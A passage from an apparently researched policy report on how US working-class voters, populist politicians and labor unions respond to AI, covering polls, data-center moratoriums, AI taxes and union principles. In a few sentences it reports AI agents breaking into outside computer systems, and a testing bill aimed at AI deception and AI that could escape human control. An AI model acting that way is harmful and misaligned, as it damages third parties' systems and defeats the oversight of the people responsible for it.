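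That poll was not about AI, and it came before much of this year's anger at data centers. Working-class voters in it also liked proposals to make corporations and billionaires pay their fair share, so it does not show that they want to leave corporations alone. But it suggests that AI policies will win more support from these voters when presented as protection for people who work than as an attack on a corrupt system. The Working Families Power poll is consistent with this, since retraining had much more support than the tax. *Class Competence* (2026) draws a more radical lesson from its own polling, arguing that progressive goals can win far more working-class support if liberals put them in terms of working-class values, and that moving to the center is not the key.

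### Whose jobs AI threatens

Some AI executives say that AI threatens office workers most. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has warned that it could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs (TechYes, 2026). Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir, told CNBC that AI will weaken the economic power of "humanities trained, largely Democratic voters" and increase that of "vocationally trained, working class, often male voters" (Fortune).

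If Karp is right and people judge AI by its effect on their own pay, there is little reason to expect a working-class base for restricting it. Electricians and roofers would have reason to welcome AI, or at least not to mind it. The most likely supporters of limits on automation would be young office workers, including many graduates.

Recent evidence supports part of this. Researchers call an occupation exposed to AI if AI could do or speed up many of its tasks. An exposed worker may simply get more done, so exposure does not necessarily mean job loss. *The atomic structure of work* (2026) finds that cognitive work is now the most exposed. This reverses a 2013 ranking that led advisers to steer workers toward cognitive work.

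*The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues on employment among workers aged 22 to 25. Between November 2022 and June 2026, it fell 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew 10% in the other three fifths. The gap has widened with every update of the data. Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap, so if AI caused the decline, it has so far mostly hurt people starting their careers.

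But not everyone in the working class is less exposed to AI. Clerks and call-center workers often have no degree, and AI can do much of their work. *The atomic structure of work* predicts that AI will reduce support staff within nearly every occupation rather than eliminate whole occupations. A law firm, for example, might keep its lawyers and employ fewer assistants. If so, some of the first people to lose jobs in white-collar workplaces would be working class. Manual workers have the least to fear from language models, but they are only part of the working class by any of the usual definitions.

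Karp's claim that manual workers will gain also depends on more than their low exposure to AI. Their pay would rise only if demand for their work held up and displaced office workers didn't compete for it. Laid-off accountants would put off remodeling their kitchens, and some might retrain as electricians. Karp's company sells AI, so it would benefit if working-class voters believed his prediction. These voters don't seem to believe it yet. Workers with less education and income are the least likely to expect AI to improve their jobs, and most respondents in the Working Families Power poll thought it would hurt truckers and shop workers.

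Working-class voters who fear losing their jobs to AI could be right even if studies rate those jobs as having low exposure, since such studies often consider only language models. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) warns that a low score on such a measure does not describe all the technology a job faces. For example, a chatbot can't drive a truck, but driverless trucks could still replace truck drivers.

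### Why people in less exposed jobs may still object

Higher energy bills give people in any job a reason to oppose data centers. Half of Americans now say data centers are mostly bad for home energy costs, up from 38% in January (Kennedy 2026, *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*). The same increase takes a larger share of a small income than of a large one. In a December 2025 survey by Blue Rose Research, 61% of respondents already said their life had become less affordable over the past year.

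Electricity bills may matter less than politicians assume, however. In a November 2025 YouGov survey, about two-thirds of respondents expected a data center to raise local electricity prices. But *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (Axios, 2026) reports that worries about the community's quality of life mattered twice as much as worries about prices in explaining whether people supported one. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who think data centers are bad for the quality of life nearby has since risen by 19 points, more than the share who think they are bad for energy costs.

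Some of this opposition is negotiable. The University of Virginia researchers asked people who did not support a local data center what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000 for households with incomes under $75,000, $25,000 for those between $75,000 and $150,000, and $50,000 for those above that (National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026)). The three groups may have been asking for similar shares of their income, since $10,000 is a quarter of what a family earning $40,000 makes, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that poorer people's opposition is weaker. Across all incomes, 22% would accept only payments above $1 million. In polling by the Rainey Center, a policy group, the prospect of electricity grid upgrades made 42% of voters more supportive of data centers. A company might therefore weaken the demand for a moratorium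 by offering the neighbors enough, but it would first have to persuade them that it would keep its word, and Third Way's *What's in It for Me?* finds that Americans do not trust technology companies or government to protect their interests.

Surveillance affects many workers whose jobs AI can't easily do, such as warehouse workers. People's World describes how Amazon uses workers' badges to record when they leave their stations, even to go to the toilet, and how too much "time off task" can lead to dismissal. Steffens, in testimony to a House committee, argued that AI monitoring makes it harder for workers to find private places to discuss pay, safety or forming a union. Americans in general also worry about privacy. When Annenberg asked about AI's effect on 13 areas of life, they were most pessimistic about privacy and data security, with 69% expecting harm and 6% expecting benefit.

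Monitoring can also make a job worse without eliminating it. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* cites a study of assembly workers who valued parts of their physical and social work but wanted relief from rushing and safety problems. Software that speeds up the line would make both problems worse. Workers like these have a direct interest in rules on monitoring, even if their jobs have low exposure to AI.

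People also worry about their families. A plumber whose own job is safe may have a daughter in customer service or a husband who processes insurance claims. This could explain why 62% of working-class voters were worried when the question included household income and people close to them, while far fewer workers in the Annenberg survey worried about their own jobs. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that more people feel threatened than work in exposed jobs.

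Finally, people may object to AI because they think the wrong people will benefit. Just 6% of respondents in the Groundwork Collaborative survey said workers would benefit from AI, as Common Dreams reports. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson have also documented that American taxes fall more heavily on labor than on capital, which in effect subsidizes replacing workers with machines even when the machines are hardly more productive (Fortune (2026)). A tax on automation would reduce that subsidy. But people who mainly object to the unfairness may not want AI restricted at all. Higher pay or a shorter week might be enough for them, and 79% of voters in the Working Families Power poll wanted companies to share their gains in these ways.

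## What do populist politicians say about AI, and what laws have they proposed?

Populists on the left and the right say much the same thing about AI, that a few very rich people are building it for their own benefit and everyone else will be worse off. Their bills overlap more than their parties' programs do, especially on children, electricity prices and the testing of advanced systems. They disagree about taxing AI companies and about what Congress must do before data center construction can resume. Both groups face opponents in their own parties who think regulation would slow growth and help China.

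### Hawley's "common man"

On September 4, 2025, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, told the National Conservatism Conference in Washington that AI threatened the liberty of the "common man". He spent much of the speech criticizing transhumanism, which *Hawley Decries Transhumanism as Elitists’ Contempt for Common People* (Adams, 2025) describes as an ideology aimed at moving beyond natural human limits, including death.

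Hawley concluded that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist," according to *Senator Hawley Warns ‘AI Threatens the Working Man’ at NatCon5* (2025), a summary from his office. He argued that the American republic rests on the worth and liberty of ordinary people. In his view, transhumanists deny that worth by treating common human limits and weaknesses as things to overcome, and AI endangers that liberty by giving more power to people who already have the most. He pointed to phones and platforms that record what people do and sell their attention, and to the prospect of millions out of work.

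Hawley's economic argument doesn't depend on his claims about transhumanism. A freight company that buys driverless trucks wants to save on wages, whether or not its managers are transhumanists. Faster, Please!, a newsletter that favors technological progress, complained that Hawley had made the AI boom into "mostly a transhumanist plot". That criticism is fair for part of the speech, but mass unemployment would be just as bad if nobody had plotted it.

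Transhumanism probably also matters to Hawley for political reasons. Accusing billionaires of contempt lets him attack them as a cultural elite without attacking wealth itself. That may be shrewd, given how badly the Working Class Project's focus groups responded to attacks on wealth.

It is less clear whom he means by the common man. His office used "the working man" in its headline, but the only job-loss figure in its extracts is one executive's prediction about entry-level white-collar jobs. UnHerd (2025) reports that he warned that truckers, cashiers and entry-level professionals would be pushed aside. That range covers almost everyone outside the elite, including many graduates.

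Hawley said that "most jobs should be reserved for humans" and that only humans should drive cars and trucks, enter into contracts, advise on critical medical treatment or act as legal agents. He wanted Americans to own their data and to be able to sue companies that use it. He also called for the full repeal of Section 230, the law that protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. For children, he suggested age checks on chatbots.

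### Hawley's bills

The strictest of Hawley's main AI bills is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which he introduced in September 2025 with Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut. It would cover any system whose training took more than 10^26 calculations, a threshold meant for the most advanced models. Developers of these systems would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing program and, on request, hand over the system's code, training data and internal parameters. Anyone who refused, or who released a system without complying, would be fined at least $1 million a day. None of Hawley's main AI bills would reserve most jobs for humans.

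The bill sets no pass mark, although the libertarian magazine Reason described this as testing and approval. A developer that took part and handed over its materials could legally release a system that had done badly in the tests. The tests would inform Congress. Within 360 days the department would have to recommend permanent rules, including licensing requirements. It would also have to develop options, including nationalization, for dealing with AI that matches or exceeds humans at most tasks and could escape their control. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

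The department would test for dangers including loss of control, use by terrorists, deception by the system itself, and "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". The bill therefore covers both the fears of AI safety advocates and the fear of losing a job, though a laboratory test can hardly measure how a model will affect employment.

Hawley's other bills address more familiar harms. Townhall's *Hawley and Blumenthal Introduce Bi-Partisan Bill Protecting Personal Data* (2025) describes a July 2025 proposal to let Americans sue companies that train AI on their personal data without consent. The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors, require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, and create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexual conduct with minors or urge them to harm themselves. The Senate Judiciary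 Committee approved it unanimously in April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Senator Josh Hawley's office, 2026).

After AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into outside computer systems, Hawley proposed a bill in the fall of 2026 that would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. He compared an AI agent to any other product whose maker is responsible for the damage it does (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, joined him on the bill (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026).

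Hawley's position on data centers moved from rules to a pause. The GRID Act, which he and Blumenthal introduced in February 2026, would require new data centers to use power sources separate from the public grid and give existing ones ten years to switch. It would also give households first claim on the grid's electricity (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bill to Prevent Data Centers from Increasing Electricity Costs*, 2026). Asked about a moratorium in March, he said only that residents would start refusing data centers unless Congress guaranteed their electricity prices and water (St. Joseph Post, *Missouri U.S. Senator on data center moratorium*, 2026).

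In November, a week after heavy Republican losses in the midterm elections, Senator Hawley called for a federal moratorium on data centers. His spokesperson said it would be lifted only if Congress guaranteed that data centers would not raise people's rates (Merino, 2026, *In first for a GOP senator, Hawley calls for data center moratorium*). The timing suggests that the election changed his tactics, but his aim was the same as in the GRID Act.

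These bills deal with work much less than the speech does. Hawley and Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, did propose in November 2025 that large companies report layoffs caused by AI to the Department of Labor. This would give the public better information but would not prevent any layoffs.

### Bannon and DeSantis

Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist, blames the access that the technology elite, whom he calls "broligarchs", have to the president. In Straight Arrow News' *Populists on the left and right see AI as a threat*, he compares the executives at Trump's 2025 inauguration to the Japanese who surrendered aboard the battleship Missouri in 1945, and Trump to the general who accepted their surrender. But he thinks the executives never gave up. "They're inside the wire," he told The New York Times.

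Bannon is more concerned with the elite's position than with its beliefs, which Hawley condemns. He wants Trump to turn on the companies. In May 2026 Bannon signed the Humans First letter, in which more than 60 Trump allies asked the president to require testing and government approval of the most powerful systems before release. Requiring approval would go further than Hawley's bill, because the government could block a release.

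Bannon's plan is weak because it depends on Trump, who disagrees with him. In September, Trump wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world was a "hoax" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Bannon also holds no office, so he cannot introduce a bill or trade votes for one.

In December 2025, Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, proposed a state "AI bill of rights" that would give parents control over their children's use of chatbots, make companies tell people when they are talking to a machine, and stop insurers from denying claims based solely on software's output. A companion proposal on data centers would keep utilities from passing the centers' costs to residents, end public subsidies for the centers, and let local governments reject them.

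DeSantis's measures resemble Hawley's bills on children and electricity, but DeSantis argued that states should make their own rules without waiting for Washington, and that a president could not cancel state laws by executive order. Republicans dominated Florida, but he faced opposition from his own party because its leaders in the state House preferred to leave AI to the federal government.

### The Republican case for leaving AI alone

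The populists' opponents have held most of the power in the Republican Party. On the day of Hawley's speech, Trump hosted technology executives at the White House and sat next to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta (WORLD's *The right’s looming war over AI*). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's adviser on AI, argued that 50 sets of state rules would burden start-ups and slow American companies while China kept advancing. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas shares this view. His SANDBOX Act would let AI companies apply for waivers from existing federal regulations, and he told Axios that the values of whichever nation wins the AI race "will dominate AI".

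Marc Andreessen, an investor whose firm backs many AI companies, argued in a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, that fear of mass unemployment rests on the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do. He said that when machines make workers more productive, prices fall, people spend what they save on other things, and that spending creates new jobs. He thought the greater danger was that China would lead in AI and spread its system of government with it.

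One argument against regulation is that it would hurt the people Hawley wants to protect, by denying them cheaper goods and better-paid work and leaving their country weaker. Trump has called AI and data centers the greatest engine of economic development in history. At Hawley's hearing on rogue agents, fellow Republicans Rick Scott and Joni Ernst both responded by citing the need to compete with China.

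The argument is stronger against some proposals than others. A long halt to data center construction could well reduce the computing power available to American companies, but a ban on AI companions for children or a rule about who pays for a power line would hardly affect the race. The case for growth also does not establish who would receive the gains. New jobs may appear years later, in other cities, and for people with other skills.

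The pro-industry camp has made some concessions. Newsweek reports that Trump said he would have signed a bill by Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, to make technology companies pay for the power plants and equipment their data centers need (*Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?*, 2026). The administration preferred voluntary commitments on the safety of AI models. In late September 2026, AI executives signed a set of these at the White House. Trump called them "morally binding", which presumably means they can't be enforced in court.

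### Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez and the moratorium

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, says that the owners of AI companies want to replace workers and keep the money. His main evidence is their own statements. The findings in his data center bill, set out in *Section by Section* (2026), quote Elon Musk saying that "AI and robots will replace all jobs" and cite a prediction by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs.

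Sanders argues that if AI can do most work, a company can raise its profits by cutting its payroll, and workers lose the bargaining strength they have because employers need them. The gains would then go to the owners unless the law directed them elsewhere. He therefore objects to letting "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" decide how the technology develops.

The executives' predictions are weak evidence that this will happen, because people who sell AI have a reason to exaggerate what it can do, and a warning about lost jobs also advertises AI to employers. In October 2025, Sanders's committee staff published an estimate that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years, but they had used ChatGPT to produce it. The executives' predictions do support the narrower claim that several of the people building AI expect it to replace many workers and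 are building it anyway.

On March 25, 2026, Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic representative from New York, announced a bill to stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers across the country. LegisLetter's *S. 4214* puts the threshold at a peak power load of 20 megawatts, so a small company's server room would not count. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Senator Bernie Sanders's office, 2026), the pause would last until national safeguards ensured that

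- AI products are safe and effective,
- workers share in the economic gains, and
- data centers do not raise utility prices, harm communities or damage the environment.

The bill would also ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar safeguards. Sanders's office presents this as a way to stop an international race to eliminate jobs or to build an AI "that destroys the planet". The ban partly addresses the argument about China, since other countries would find it harder to use American equipment to get ahead during the pause. But it would not stop China from using its own chips, and American companies would still be unable to expand at home.

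The moratorium is mainly a bargaining tool. The industry badly wants data centers, so a ban on them would give it a reason to accept the laws that Sanders wants. The ban has no end date and would continue until Congress passed comprehensive legislation that "expressly terminates the moratorium", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Congress has struggled to pass even narrow AI laws, so it might take years to pass one that covers safety, wages and the environment together. The bill would slow the growth of AI, but existing data centers could keep running.

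Ocasio-Cortez puts less weight on jobs. When she announced the bill, she spoke of immigration agents using AI to watch Americans, sexual deepfakes of women and children, and rising electric bills. Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) reports that she introduced the House version in June with nine Democratic cosponsors. By March, according to Sanders's office, more than 100 communities had already passed their own moratoriums.

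By September, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, were preparing a bill to ban AI models that could surpass human cognition. The bill would come closer than the moratorium to forbidding a kind of AI outright. It would also bring left populists very close to the position of the AI safety advocates who fear those systems most.

### Casar's tax and jobs program

Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wants AI companies to pay for the jobs their products destroy. His AI Tax and Work Protection Act, introduced in August 2026, would tax large AI companies on their revenue from AI products or the value of the tokens they sell, whichever is higher. Tokens are the small units of text or other data that a model processes, and companies commonly charge by the token. The rate would rise with the unemployment rate (Representative Greg Casar's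 office, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026).

Some models are free for anyone to download and run, so there may be no seller to tax. In those cases, a company that used the model to cut its labor costs would pay the tax.

The money would go to a new Work Protection Administration, named after the Works Progress Administration of the 1930s. It would give grants to states, cities, tribes, nonprofits, unions and schools to hire people to build housing, repair infrastructure and care for children and the elderly. These jobs would be better than the ones many working-class people have now. According to PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, they would have to offer at least 30 hours a week, health coverage comparable to that of federal employees and 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave.

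Casar chose to tax tokens because AI companies may not make profits for years. A tax on profits would raise nothing if employers laid people off while the companies were still losing money, as he explains in Common Dreams. He also thinks the tax would save some jobs by making it less profitable to automate them.

The tax might raise a lot of money even if AI does not replace millions of workers, because AI companies could sell enormous numbers of taxable tokens to people who use them to work faster without losing their jobs. One supporter, the computer scientist Serena Booth, said instead that the tax would raise little if Silicon Valley was wrong about replacing millions of workers. Because the tax rate is linked to unemployment, it would also rise in an ordinary recession that had nothing to do with AI, just as businesses were short of money. The rule for free models would require officials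 to decide whether a company had used one to cut labor costs or merely to improve its service.

Casar's plan is more specific about displaced workers than anything Hawley or Bannon has offered. He rejects a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone that some technology executives favor, because he does not want to make high unemployment tolerable. His emphasis on work matches the message that did better in the Working Class Project's poll, but he also attacks the wealthy with his slogan that "AI billionaires" must not get rich by putting people out of work.

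Casar has also written the Stop AI Price Gouging and Wage Fixing Act. Under that bill, a company could not let software use personal data to set a different price or wage for each person. For example, it could stop a delivery app from offering each driver the lowest pay they had accepted before.

### Democrats who disagreed

Left populists also face opposition from Democrats. Heer (2025), in *Corporate Democrats Are Foolishly Surrendering the AI Fight*, accused House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries of filling a new AI commission with friends of the industry, including a member who owned more than $40 million of Microsoft stock. Heer, who writes for the left-wing magazine The Nation, argued that the leaders were "following the money," but that is only one possible explanation. Some Democrats share Republicans' concern about China. Daly (2026) reported in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill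 to impose AI data center moratorium* that most lawmakers in both parties rejected the moratorium when Sanders announced it, and that Senator John Fetterman of Pennsylvania objected that it would help China.

The party has since moved toward Sanders. Two weeks after the midterms, leading and incoming House Democrats called for a national moratorium (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). Not all House Democrats joined them, and presumably few did from districts that depend on construction work. Several building trades unions oppose a pause.

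### The fight over state laws

The two kinds of populist united against federal preemption before either had much success with a bill of its own. In May 2025, House Republicans passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. Cruz led the effort in the Senate, where negotiators tied the ban to federal broadband money. Bannon and Hawley opposed it alongside nearly all Democrats, and on July 1 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

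The vote makes opposition look stronger than it was. A compromise between Cruz and another Republican had just collapsed, and once the ban was certain to lose, Cruz himself voted to remove it. He said afterward that he still expected to succeed. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republican leaders tried again in November 2025, hoping to use the annual defense bill. That attempt also failed.

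Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on December 11, 2025 that directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to fight state AI laws in court. States with "onerous" laws would also lose access to some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), objected that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). On this view, the order could lead to lawsuits and cost states money, but only Congress or a court could override the laws. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii and a group of colleagues introduced a bill to repeal the order (Senator Brian Schatz's office).

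Legal pressure can lead a state to weaken its AI law before any judge rules. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law with a weaker one based on notifying people, while lawsuits by the Justice Department and Musk's xAI were pending. EPIC said that the new law dropped many important safety and testing requirements. But the legislature had amended the original law before, so the lawsuits may not have been the main cause. In July, the Federal Trade Commission asked for public comment on a statement that laws like Colorado's are invalid where they conflict with federal rules. EPIC replied that the commission had no power to preempt such laws.

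Meanwhile, members of both parties began to treat preemption as something they could trade. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a June draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were discussing a broader exchange in September, in which the federal government would gain the power to block unsafe models and override state AI laws. That offer might tempt a populist because it would provide something like the approval system Bannon wants, but it would also limit the states' freedom to act, which DeSantis defended.

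Obernolte and Trahan's bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still protect minors and make rules for businesses that use AI. Most of the workplace rules that voters favored in the union polls, such as telling workers when software is tracking them, apply to employers and would probably still be allowed.

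As of late November 2026, Congress had still not passed a law preempting state AI laws. The Democrats were about to take over the House, and Trahan was calling for "floor preemption", under which a federal law would replace weaker state rules and leave more protective ones in place. This would satisfy many of the states' defenders, but companies would get much less of the uniformity they wanted from preemption. It could also lead to years of legal disputes over whether a state rule or the federal one protects people more.

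### How the two populisms compare

| | Right populists | Left populists |
|---|---|---|
| Villain | A technology elite that looks down on ordinary people and has too much influence over Trump | Billionaires who own AI companies and want to replace workers |
| Main harms | Harm to children, lost work, surveillance, higher bills, loss of human dignity | Lost work, inequality, surveillance, higher bills, environmental damage |
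| Main remedies | Mandatory testing, lawsuits, limits on chatbots for minors, separate power for data centers | A construction pause, an AI tax, public jobs, a ban on AI that surpasses humans |
| Who should hold power over AI | Courts and Congress (Hawley), the president (Bannon) or the states (DeSantis) | Congress, regulators and local communities |

Populists on the right and left often attack the same people, such as Musk, Zuckerberg and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and both quote AI executives' own warnings about jobs. The left's objections are economic, while the right's are partly cultural, as the usual distinction between them would predict.

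The larger difference between left and right populists is over who should control AI, even when they agree that AI companies have too much power. Straight Arrow News contrasts Casar, who wants Congress to limit concentrated power and fund regulators, with Bannon, who wants a president to use concentrated power against the industry. Hawley fits neither description. Several of the bills he writes with Democrats rely on lawsuits, which suits a party that distrusts federal agencies, but his testing bill would give a federal department the most valuable secrets of private companies.

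Populist politicians' bills overlap most on protecting children. The GUARD Act's sponsors include Mike Lee of Utah, one of the most conservative senators, and Peter Welch of Vermont, a liberal Democrat (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors*). The next largest overlap is on AI testing, which Blumenthal and Hawley are working on together. Sanders's moratorium also includes a federal safety review among its conditions. Semafor reports hopes for a joint effort to stop the government from buying people's personal data from brokers.

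Hawley and Sanders have both proposed a pause on data centers, but they would end it under different conditions. Hawley's would end once Congress protected people from higher rates, whereas Sanders's would continue until Congress had also dealt with safety, workers' share of the gains and the environment. The two senators could therefore both vote to start a moratorium and later disagree on a vote to end it. Raphael Warnock, a Democratic senator from Georgia, has proposed a third version for his state that would let individual projects go ahead if they did not raise bills, pollute or depend on secret deals with officials.

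Many critics of data centers would not vote for a national pause. Roger Marshall, a Republican senator from Kansas, supports local moratoriums, and Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, froze new approvals until the state had audited data centers. Senator Katie Britt of Alabama, another Republican, said that the country needs neither a national moratorium nor "a data center on every corner" (Semafor's *Britt*). The AI strategist Matt Hasan told Newsweek that a coalition demanding accountability is not the same as one prepared to stop construction nationally. The coalition demanding accountability seems to be far larger.

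Casar's tax would divide populists in the two parties most sharply. It combines a new tax, a new federal agency and grants to unions, and few Republicans of any kind vote for those. All the sponsors named in its announcement were Democrats. Hawley put his call for a moratorium in a list of priorities that also included cutting off money for Planned Parenthood, the abortion provider. Sanders could support the moratorium and Hawley's call to fund rural hospitals, but he could hardly support the Planned Parenthood cut. A joint bill on AI would have to leave out the other causes that each side wants to attach.

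Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate. In *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that in September senators saw no progress on Sanders's proposed ban, Hawley's safety bill or a bill by Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, requiring a way to shut down AI systems. Even bills with support from both parties can fail if leaders never schedule a vote.

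### Speaking for voters

When an interviewer asked Hawley in 2026 whether Congress was gaining momentum to act on data centers, he replied, "Only with voters" (News From The States). Politicians on both sides say that momentum is growing among voters, and polls support this for the public as a whole. There is much less polling evidence that working-class voters respond to populist messages about AI.

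Heer argues that Democrats could use AI to win back the working class. He cites a Pew poll in which 64% of all Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and Democratic victories in three states in 2025. Neither shows whether AI swayed people without degrees more than graduates. To test his claim properly, researchers would need to show some working-class voters Hawley's or Sanders's message and check whether their choice of candidate changed, compared with similar voters who had not seen it.

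Applause for these speeches doesn't show working-class support, because the audiences were mostly from another class. Hawley made his "common man" speech at a conference for conservative activists and thinkers. He returned to the subject in 2026 before about 500 guests at a black-tie gala for American Compass, a right-populist think tank. He may still have described working-class fears accurately.

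The politicians' bills also differ from what working-class voters said they wanted. In the Working Families Power poll, free retraining and advance notice before a company replaced jobs with AI were among the most popular ideas. None of the main bills from Hawley, Sanders or Casar would itself require that notice, and Casar's program is designed to create jobs rather than retrain workers. The bills come closest to these voters' views on data centers. Most of the voters wanted a pause for study, which is milder than Sanders's proposal to stop construction until Congress settles the future of work.

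## What do labor unions want, and where do they disagree?

Labor unions are the largest organizations that claim to represent working-class Americans. Nearly all want rules on how employers use AI, and only a few want to slow AI development. They mainly disagree about data centers, which give construction workers years of work but run software that could replace members of other unions.

Unions represent a small part of the working class. About one in ten American workers belongs to a union, and in private industry outside construction the share was 5.9% in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026). In 2016, about 42% of workers covered by union contracts had at least a bachelor's degree, and the share has probably grown since. Some of the most outspoken unions on AI represent teachers, nurses and professors, so a union leader who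 talks about "workers" may mean people whom most pollsters would not count as working class.

### The AFL-CIO's eight principles

The AFL-CIO launched its Workers First Initiative on AI in October 2025, when it had 63 member unions. AFL-CIO calls it the labor movement's first comprehensive agenda on the technology. It combines a set of principles with a program to educate and mobilize members, and it supports a task force of state labor federations that lobbies for AI laws. The AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence: Principles to Protect Workers* (2025) lists eight priorities:

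1. **Bargaining.** Employers should negotiate with unions over new technology. If AI costs jobs, workers should get advance notice, income support and retraining. Employers should not be able to use surveillance to stop people from organizing, for example with systems that alert managers when someone says the word "union".
2. **Limits at work.** Workers should know what data their employer collects about them and have to opt in. A human should review automated decisions, and workers should be able to appeal decisions about schedules, pay, discipline, hiring and firing.
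3. **Creative work.** AI companies should need consent, and should pay, before they train systems on people's creative work.
4. **Training.** Unions and employers should run training together, mainly through apprenticeships and union training centers.
5. **Research.** When taxpayers fund AI research, workers and unions should take part in it.
6. **Transparency and liability.** Employers should explain automated decisions in plain language. Workers should be free to override an AI system when their professional judgment tells them to, especially if lives are at risk. Companies whose systems harm people should face significant financial penalties.
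7. **Government purchases.** Public agencies should not buy unsafe AI, and should negotiate with their own workforce before they bring in tools that affect jobs or services.
8. **Civil rights and democracy.** The law should bar automated discrimination and punish people who use AI to undermine elections.

None of these measures would stop anyone from building AI. The principles don't mention data centers or set special rules for the most advanced models. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads California's labor federation and co-chairs the state task force, said at the launch that unregulated AI "poses an existential threat to workers, the public and humanity". But most of the measures she was endorsing concern who decides how an employer uses software.

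The first principle's demands for advance notice and retraining match what working-class voters told pollsters. Some of the principles would also benefit unions as organizations by bringing trainees to union centers and giving unions a role in public research.

Industry groups had objected to the AFL-CIO's state campaign before the principles came out. In August 2025, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Rob Atkinson, who runs the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a tech industry group, calling the campaign "Luddite-inspired." He argued that limiting AI's productivity gains would slow wage and economic growth. He said progress often comes from technologies that replace workers, citing the decline in elevator operators as one example. He thought unions should instead push for better programs for displaced workers.

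The AFL-CIO wants those programs too, so the disagreement is over whether workers should have any power before layoffs happen. Seth Harris, a former acting labor secretary, defended the campaign by arguing that it is reasonable to try to reduce the risks to workers even though nobody knows how large they are. Atkinson's argument also applies much better to some union demands than to others. Requiring a driver in every self-driving truck might well make freight more expensive, but telling workers that software is tracking them would hardly slow the economy.

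### Winning protection in a contract

Unions can get these protections by bargaining with employers or by persuading lawmakers to require them. The best-known AI clauses came from the Hollywood strikes of 2023. *How Major Labor Unions are Positioning on AI* (Mills Rodrigo, 2025) reports that the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, won rules on consent and pay for digital copies of performers, and the Writers Guild of America won limits on how studios can use AI on scripts.

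The writers' clause shows how a contract can protect jobs without banning a technology. Writers feared that studios would generate a rough script with software, then hire a person to fix it for a lower fee and a lesser credit. Under the 2023 agreement, text written by AI does not count as literary or source material, so a writer who reworks an AI draft does not lose credit or pay. The studio must tell the writer if any material it provides came from AI, and it cannot require anyone to use AI. Writers may use it themselves if the studio agrees. Studios can still generate drafts, but they have much less to gain from doing so.

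Few workers could win a clause like that. The writers had been on strike for nearly five months, in an industry that depends on their scripts. A supermarket cashier without a union has nobody to negotiate for her. Even a strong union can bargain only over what its own employer does, so a contract with a hospital chain can't affect how OpenAI trains its next model.

For this reason, labor's own policy experts want Congress to make unions easier to form. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, a November 2026 brief in a series with the AFL-CIO's technology institute, argues that workers know best how AI affects their jobs and need unions to act on that knowledge. Its main remedy is the Protecting the Right to Organize (PRO) Act, a bill unions have sought since long before chatbots became a concern. The bill would raise fines on employers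 who break labor law and ban them from making staff attend anti-union meetings. If it passed, new unions could bargain over AI, but they could just as well focus on wages or health insurance.

### The Teamsters' bills on driverless trucks

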